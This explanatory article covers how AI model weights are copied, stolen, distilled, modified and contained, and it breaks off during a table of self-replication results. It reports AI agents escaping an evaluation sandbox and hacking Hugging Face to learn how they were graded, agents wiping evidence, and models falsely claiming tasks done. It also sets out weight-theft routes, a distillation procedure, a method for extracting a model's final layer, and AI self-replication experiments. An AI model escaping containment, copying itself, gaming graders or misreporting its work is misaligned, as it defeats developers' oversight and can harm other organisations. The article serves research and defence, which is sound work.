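# Copying, modifying and containing AI systems: the risks and the safeguards before deployment

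## What does it mean to copy, modify or contain an AI system?

An AI model is a set of computer files. The largest file holds the model's weights, the numbers tuned during training that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it or pass it on. Copying, modifying or containing an AI system therefore mostly means acting on files and the machines that run them. The risks depend on who does this and whether anyone else could stop them.

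### What the files hold

The leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight, or parameter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weights get their values. When the model makes mistakes on training examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The first and largest round of training, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what that money buys is stored in the weights.

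Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its weights. It requires the weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model works with), a description of the network's design, and code that puts these together. PBS recounts that when Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023, it published both this inference code and the weights. The code is short and much of it is standard, but nobody could quickly recreate the weights from scratch.

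A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To browse the web, write files or work on a task for hours, it needs a harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in steps. Bengio and colleagues call this "scaffolding" and distinguish the model from the system built on it: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Some safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, are in the software around the model. Someone who obtains only the weights gets the model without those filters and can build a harness that has none.

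Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can use it to remove those refusals.

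### How large the file is, and what a copy costs

The size of a weights file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the file spends on each one. Eight bits make a byte, so:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte when each parameter is stored in 8 bits, or one byte. It takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and half a terabyte at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. Models of this size are already public. Metavert's *Open-Weight Models* lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 2.4 trillion.

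If a model's weights take up a terabyte, they fit on one consumer hard drive. Transferring them takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten. If the drive costs $200 and training the model cost $200 million, the copy is a million times cheaper than the original. These prices are illustrative, but copying would still be far cheaper than training at any plausible prices.

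Running the copy is harder because the weights have to fit in the memory of AI chips. A high-end chip holds very roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs about four to thirteen chips, not counting working memory. Metavert notes that few organisations can serve the largest open models, and that most users reach them through a paid service. Size therefore gives some protection against hobbyists, but much less against a company, state or criminal group that can rent the chips, and smaller models need far less hardware.

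### Open and closed weights

The 2026 paper *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* defines a closed model as one that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure, and returns text. It defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of its design, and enough code to run it on any input.

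There are many levels of access between total secrecy and total openness, as the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, also notes, and Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of them. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney offers its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic let outside programmers send requests to Claude 4 from their own software, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its service. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are available for download. A few projects also publish their training data and code. Most open-weight developers do not, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for an open-weight model.

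Downloading a model's weights is the step that matters most for control. When outsiders use a model through a service, even one that lets them fine-tune it, the weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for misuse, fix a fault for everyone at once, or cut off a customer. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

Models that anyone can download are also not far behind the best. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research putting the lag at 6 to 12 months. In September, RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, described "increasing parity" between the two. If the lag holds, a developer that keeps a dangerous ability behind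 a closed service has about a year before anyone can download a model with a comparable ability.

### Three operations, three kinds of actor

Copying a model means making another usable set of its files. Developers do this constantly because serving millions of customers requires loading the same weights onto many machines. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model also copies it, with the developer's permission. Copying without permission is theft or leakage, and moving weights or data out of a protected system without permission is called exfiltration. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains similar abilities. It is a borderline case because it can reproduce much of what a model does without copying its files.

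Modifying a model means changing its weights, usually by fine-tuning. Authorised examples include adapting a model to legal drafting or to a language with few speakers online. What counts as unauthorised is less clear than with copying. An outsider who changes a closed model's weights has gained access to them without permission. With open weights, the developer has often permitted modification in general, and the objection is to a particular use. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, says that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The licence or the law may forbid such a use, but neither lets the developer switch off the modified copy.

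Containment, or boxing, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through chosen channels. The usual method is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A developer who tests a model in a sandbox is using containment as intended. Containment fails when a person or the system itself opens a channel the developer did not choose. A different problem arises when someone the developer never approved isolates the system.

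The actor can be an outsider, someone inside the developer's organisation, or the AI system itself. The table gives one unauthorised or unintended example for each combination.

| | Copy | Modify | Contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outsider** | A thief takes closed weights from a data centre (no confirmed public case as of December 2025) | A user fine-tunes a downloaded image model to produce illegal material (documented) | A fraudster runs a downloaded model on private machines, out of the developer's sight (hard to count, for that reason) |
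| **Insider** | An employee carries the weights out on a drive (illustration) | An engineer trains in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present (illustration) | A tester leaves internet access open during an evaluation (documented) |
| **AI system** | An agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, known as autonomous replication (hypothetical outside experiments) | An agent that helps to train a successor slips changes into the training data (illustration) | Agents leave a sandbox and reach the internet (documented) |

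Careless testers have an entry because mistakes matter as much as malice. *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* (Simonnet) reviews recent cases in which agents got out of evaluation environments and compromised other organisations' systems. One was a genuine escape through a previously unknown software flaw. In two others, the testers had left internet access open.

### The two sides of containment

A developer's sandbox protects the world from the AI system inside it. OpenAI relied on one in July 2026, when it tested models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether an AI can find and exploit software vulnerabilities (Furze, 2026, *Rogue AI*). To learn what the models could do at full strength, OpenAI relaxed some of its usual cybersecurity safeguards and used an isolated environment to keep the models off the open internet. The isolation failed, and hundreds of agents reached the internet and hacked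 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to find out how the evaluation was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). Developers have good reason to relax safeguards for such a test, because a model that holds back gives a misleading result, but doing so leaves fewer protections if the sandbox fails.

A copy of an AI system can also run outside containment, on someone else's computer where nobody else can see it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe how they use, adapt or redistribute it. This privacy is often harmless or beneficial. A clinic may run a model on its own computers so that patient records never reach a third party, but a fraudster who runs a copy has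 the same privacy.

Developers can look for indirect signs of misuse by studying abuse of comparable models that they do host, monitoring modified versions that people post publicly, and sharing warnings with each other. They can also build in watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a model's outputs or descendants, though both are harder to maintain when users control the weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, indirect monitoring does not fully replace direct monitoring.

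A developer's sandbox is also harder to build than a private user's box, because it has to contain a system that may be very good at finding flaws in software. A private user only has to keep other people from looking inside, and an ordinary computer behind a locked door mostly does that.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

After the Hugging Face incident, people began using phrases such as "rogue AI" for quite different kinds of events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut worries that without these distinctions people talk past each other, overreacting to some incidents and underreacting to others.

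Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, through technical means or trickery. Human criminals have done it for decades. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year but still calls it largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and patching the flaws that attackers use. Breaking out means getting past the boundary meant to contain the system. The agents in OpenAI's test broke out of their sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face. Sourbut counts both breaking in and breaking out as having already happened.

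Sourbut writes that full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". On a natural reading, a full escape needs a copy as well as a breakout. An agent that reaches the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers still depends on those servers, and the developer can shut them down. To escape that control, the agent would need its weights running on other machines with enough chips to hold them. Insider infiltration suggests an AI system misusing access its developer gave it, as a disloyal employee might, which would require no breakout.

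Some people dispute that the incidents so far show AI "going rogue". Oli Buckley, a cyber security professor, rejects that reading of the OpenAI case in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and then wiping the evidence. The same article quotes an objection to calling agents "rogue" because, in an Anthropic case, they had done what people told them to do. The dispute matters a great deal for how developers should train models but less for containment, because a sandbox that lets an agent onto the open internet has failed even if the agent was following instructions.

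### Why the safeguards before release matter most

If a developer finds a fault in a closed model, it can patch the model for every user, add a filter or withdraw the service. If it has published the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies other people hold. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier for many casual users, but a motivated person can still use a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy across several jurisdictions, warns that nobody can recall a released model, and it found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release one.

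Stolen model weights are as hard to recall as published ones, and probably more dangerous, because closed models are on average more capable and a thief has none of a company's reputational, legal or commercial reasons to keep safeguards in place. "Before release" therefore has to include the period when the weights are on the developer's machines and no one has decided whether to publish them.

The case for caution is weaker for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for these models, and being unable to recall them matters little. Some people would judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the dangers that existing models and other technologies already pose. That seems a sensible test for a single release, but many small increases can add up to a large one. *Open Technical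 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

The developer has to make this judgement early, with limited evidence. Other people will fine-tune the model, so the developer has to consider what it could do with its refusals trained away, as well as testing it as it stands. Users may still find abilities that the tests missed, or build a better harness a year later, and either will apply to every copy already in circulation.

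## How can people copy a model without permission?

Someone who wants another developer's model can steal the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn the methods behind it and build something similar. Only stealing the weights gives them the model itself. Most of the public evidence concerns imitation, probably because imitators have to use the developer's service, where the developer can see their activity.

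### Taking the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), describes how a thief might get at the files containing a leading model's weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them on real systems, though not necessarily against AI companies.

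| Category | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Flaws in the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific methods | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation |
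| Reaching guarded data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's code or equipment |
| People | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind a single operation. From weakest to strongest, the classes are amateurs, professionals looking for easy targets, criminal syndicates and insiders, routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and those agencies' highest-priority operations. By definition, each class can do everything the classes below it can. RAND's five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, each match one class.

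The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with commonplace security. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for a state, so a company that has protected itself well against criminals may still be vulnerable to those eight. A method counted as successful if it helped an attacker along the way, even if several more steps remained, so a high score doesn't mean that stealing weights is easy. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but agreed much less about what the strongest attackers could do.

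Terabytes of data leaving a network are easier to notice or block than a short document, so the size of the file helps the defender. But customers use the leading models around the clock, so a developer can't keep the weights on a disconnected machine. According to RAND, a thief who has the file needs only computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of text a model works with), and a description of the model's design, which the thief might work out from the weights.

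When a developer shares a model's weights with selected outsiders, the file is safe only if every recipient protects it. The best-known leak of a leading model's weights followed such a release. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and met its conditions. In early March, someone posted the weights for anyone to download, and Meta had no way to get the copies back. RAND counts at least one such irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", and also cites a leak that the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024.

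By December 2025, no theft of a leading developer's closed weights had been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence that no state has stolen any. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-class state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. It is better evidence that nobody has stolen weights in order to publish them, since a copy would probably have turned up online.

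### Training an imitation

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, needs no break-in. The stronger model is usually called the teacher and the model in training the student. A typical unauthorised campaign goes roughly like this:

1. The copier opens accounts with the teacher's service, or buys access through a reseller.
2. It sends large numbers of prompts that exercise an ability it wants, such as fixing faults in code, and saves the answers.
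3. It throws out poor answers, sometimes by asking the teacher to grade them.
4. It fine-tunes the student to reproduce the answers that remain.
5. It may continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and a score for each attempt steers its training. The teacher can supply both the tasks and the scores.

In the fourth step, suppose the prompt is x and the teacher's answer is a string of tokens y₁, y₂, … y_T. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

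loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token in the answer. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write. The formula doesn't use the teacher's weights, so the student can have a different size and design.

Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model, against its terms of service.

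A model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer, is especially useful to someone copying the model, and some developers now show customers only a summary of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that, in a test by Anthropic, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tasks, and the students with exact traces also did better, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective, but a student that sees only summaries can still learn to program well.

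### What a distilled copy keeps and loses

A distilled copy mainly picks up the abilities that the original model showed in its answers to the copier's prompts. A student model trained on millions of coding answers should get better at coding, but may learn little about medicine or Finnish. The student also depends on its own pre-training, so the copier needs a reasonably strong model to start from. This is one reason distillation is more useful to an established laboratory than to a hobbyist.

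The student may lack the teacher's safeguards. It doesn't inherit the filters around the teacher. It could learn the teacher's habit of refusing dangerous requests, but only if the training data contains refusals, and a copier collecting useful answers has every reason to discard those.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) concludes that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards. This seems right, but a distilled model can still be safe if its developer adds refusals and filters. Anthropic later complained in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies have released such models without safeguards to match their abilities. It gives the example of Zhipu, a Chinese developer that it accuses of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

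### The campaigns alleged against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running large distillation campaigns against Claude. It said that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all, and it attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says that the laboratories used resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

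A single prompt in such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request, all aimed at one narrow ability. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data even when the original reasoning is hidden. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

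The September figures are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives its count for five of the seven laboratories accused. The periods differ, so the last column gives each total as a daily average.

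| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

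At July's average rate, DeepSeek would have needed less than five hours to pass the total that Anthropic alleged against it in February. Some of the increase could come from better detection rather than more copying.

The methods also seem to have widened. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys among them. It also describes companies passing their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and buying transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. If so, some people whose words became training data did not know that Claude was involved.

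Other accusers have joined Anthropic. On September 8 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). According to EconoTimes's summary, the agencies said Chinese companies began drawing on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in late 2024 or earlier. Later in September OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into repeating that reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

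DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American agencies' claims as "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports.

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These claims are fairly specific, but only someone with Anthropic's records could check them. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

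Measuring how much the copying helped is even harder. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Counting exchanges can't establish this, because a million well-chosen answers might teach a student model more than ten million repetitive ones, and the laboratories also do their own research. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

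### What the countermeasures have achieved

Developers began by looking for suspicious accounts and closing them, which is slow work against a reseller with thousands in reserve. By the autumn of 2026 they were also trying to make each account less useful. 许 describes three layers in Anthropic's defences:

- Limits on access to reasoning. With some recent models, customers who opened programming accounts after August 31 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which had been a way to coax out hidden reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
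- Classifiers, which are programs that detect and block attempts at extraction. They have stopped requests to translate the hidden reasoning into another language, for example.
- Costs for persistence. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block.

In October Anthropic announced that, on early evidence, these methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract by a factor of 10 to 100, or around 90 to 99% (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

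The cut is large, but it doesn't end distillation. If a campaign the size of Alibaba's alleged one collected 90 to 99% less, it would still get the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million exchanges. Anthropic can also only count the extraction it detects, so its figures would not include copiers who have learned to look like ordinary customers. Copiers can still train on answers they collected before the change.

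OpenAI reports similar progress. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O’Shei reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests cover only the attacks that OpenAI thought to try, and copiers will look for others. OpenAI also closes thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

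Safeguards against copying also affect honest customers. Some programmers had to rewrite software that relied on editing a conversation, and Anthropic's classifiers block a small number of legitimate requests, under 0.1%. O’Shei also objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and a user who can't read it may notice only after the damage is done. Showing it helps customers supervise an agent, but it also helps competitors train their own.

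Blocking distillers also means losing paying customers. Anthropic says this has cost it meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. If only one developer blocks distillers, they can move to whichever strong model has the weakest defences.

### Recovering part of the weights through the service

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but a commercial model's answers can also reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models by sending them ordinary queries.

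A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and at each step it gives every token a score for how well it would fit next. It computes the scores in two stages. Most of the network turns the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden state, and h is called the model's hidden width. The final layer then multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, to produce l scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

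scores = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. One version of LLaMA has 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096. Each answer contains 32,000 scores, but they come from only 4,096 numbers, so they can't vary freely. In a model with three tokens and a hidden width of two, the three scores in each answer form a point in three-dimensional space, and all these points lie on one plane through the origin. An observer who collected a few points would see the plane and know that the width was two.

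The same reasoning works at full size. Suppose an observer sends n different prompts and puts the resulting lists of scores side by side as the columns of a table, Q. If H is the table of the hidden states behind them, then

Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ h

The rank of a table is the largest number of its columns that aren't combinations of one another. W has only h columns and H only h rows, so the rank of Q can't exceed h however many prompts the observer sends. If W and H both have rank h, as they nearly always do in practice, the rank of Q equals h once there are enough prompts. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the rank rose with each new query until it stopped at 2,048, the model's true width. Because computers round numbers, Carlini and colleagues found the stopping point by looking for a sharp drop in the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes.

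A standard factorisation of Q then gives a scrambled version of the final layer, W × G, where G is an h-by-h table that the observer doesn't know. The observer can't work out G from the scores, because a model with final layer W × G and hidden states G⁻¹ × H would produce exactly the same scores.

Commercial services didn't show customers every token's score, but some revealed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct all the scores. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission, checked the results with the company and then deleted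 the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

An attacker who recovers the final layer has only a small part of the model. That layer holds about 131 million parameters, or roughly 2%, of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, and about 0.4% of the 65-billion version. It does nothing useful without the rest of the network, and extending the attack to earlier layers is hard. Earlier methods for extracting whole networks worked only on much smaller and simpler ones, and needed finer control over the inputs and more precise outputs than a language model's service provides. The attack matters more because it revealed exact details that the models' makers had kept secret, such as a model's hidden width, which is a fair clue to its total size.

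### Taking the know-how

A competitor may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a RAND study, examines how developers might protect this knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better network design, a way to clean training data, a fine-tuning method or a trick for running a model more cheaply.

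Such ideas are very valuable. For language models between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If a rival's methods kept improving at that rate, a laboratory that learned them a year early could do almost three times as much with the same chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 ways insights could leak or an adversary could take them. They propose five levels of protection, one for each of the five classes of attacker in RAND's earlier work. The levels supplement the protection of weights, partly because someone who steals the weights can often learn something about how the developer made them.

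Ideas are harder to guard than files. A terabyte of weights can be kept on a few secured servers, while an idea may be in code, design documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who works with it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an insight as compact as attention, the central mechanism in modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A developer can monitor its network for terabyte-sized transfers, but that won't catch a researcher revealing an idea in conversation.

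Engineers also have to know a technique to use it, so keeping it secret slows their work. And putting a product on sale reveals some ideas. When a company releases a model that visibly reasons before answering, its competitors learn that the approach works, even if they don't know the details.

For these reasons, the experts worried about people at least as much as computers. They rated human routes, including careless conversation and conference talks, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know any complete insight and fewer machines hold it. The two lowest of the five security levels mostly involve good practice that many companies may already follow. The third adds formal classification of information and programmes to detect disloyal or careless staff. The top two could require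 isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and a company might not manage them without government help.

Some insights may not deserve protection. Many spread through published research, and other laboratories may independently discover a secret one within weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ideas a developer should protect or share.

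Stolen know-how is less immediately useful than stolen weights. A thief with the weights can run the model as soon as it has the chips, while a thief with a training method still needs data, skilled engineers and enough computing power to train its own model, though it could sell the method to someone who has them. For a well-equipped laboratory, the method may be more valuable than the weights, because it can improve every model the laboratory trains afterwards.

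## Can an AI system copy itself, and what abilities does that take?

An AI agent, like a person, can copy a model. Open-weight models have set up working copies of themselves on other machines with no human help after the first instruction. Researchers told the models to do this in closed test networks, where they had deliberately left the target machines vulnerable. None of the main published experiments involved a leading closed model copying its own weights.

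An AI system doesn't need to be self-aware to copy itself. A complete copy consists of the weights, the harness and a prompt that gives the new copy its task. An agent can install these by running ordinary commands, much as an engineer does when setting up a model on a new server. It is harder to get the weights, find a machine that can run them and keep control of that machine.

### RepliBench's four abilities

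The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the British institute built in 2025. It splits autonomous replication into four abilities and tests each one separately:

- Obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies. In one task the agent opens an account with a cloud provider. In another it forges a photograph and an identity card to get past the checks that banks run on new customers.
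- Exfiltrating weights. The agent has to move a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength.
- Replicating onto computers. The agent deploys copies across a network, and the researchers see whether a copy can then do the same.
- Persisting there, which means keeping access to the machines and staying out of human control for long periods. One task is to build a system for directing a whole network of machines.

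The paper lists 86 tasks in 20 families and reports results for five leading models of the time, while the institute's web summary lists 65 tasks and seven models. All the tests ran in sandboxes, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

The best model, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is

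1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which passes 50% once p reaches about 6.7%. A model could therefore meet this standard on a task that it fails more than nine times in ten.

The models did best with well-defined interfaces, such as a cloud provider's website or a cryptocurrency payment. They persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get past realistic defences protecting model weights or to set up copies that would keep running. The institute expected the identity check to become easier as image generators improved. Some failures may not have reflected a lack of ability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

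Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. A model that can't do one of the necessary steps probably can't replicate, but a model that passes each of their tests separately might still fail to combine the steps.

That argument holds only if the steps are necessary. An agent that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need to rent any, so it can skip the identity check. An open-weight model doesn't have to steal its own weights. The agents in the 2026 experiments skipped both steps.

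### The "red line" dispute

In December 2024, before RepliBench appeared, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. Several international statements on AI safety had listed self-replication among the few things an AI system should never do. Meta's Llama model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90%. A trial counted as a success only if the new copy worked like the original, ran separately from it and stayed running.

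Critics replied that the task was easy. The models already had access to their own files and a harness that let them run commands, so they mostly had to copy the files, start a program, check that it was running and fix any errors. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without anyone thinking they had escaped human control.

The critics were right about the difficulty, since the Fudan experiment tested only one of RepliBench's four abilities, replicating onto computers, and in an easy form. But it did show that a publicly downloadable model could carry out the installation and fix problems along the way. Later experiments built on this result. In 2025 the Fudan group reported a 70% success rate for a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which again had direct access to the target machine.

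AI companies have since given the red line less weight in their policies. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from its thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

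### Breaking in, then copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, published an experiment in which the agent had to break into the target before copying anything.

Each run used two isolated environments on one server. The agent started in one, and the other held a website with a security flaw. The agent received a single prompt to exploit the flaw, take control of the target machine and install a complete copy of a model and its harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers used four types of flaw across the project, all common in real software, but each target had only one easily exploited flaw and no further defences.

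| Model | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
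| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Its own | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Its own | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

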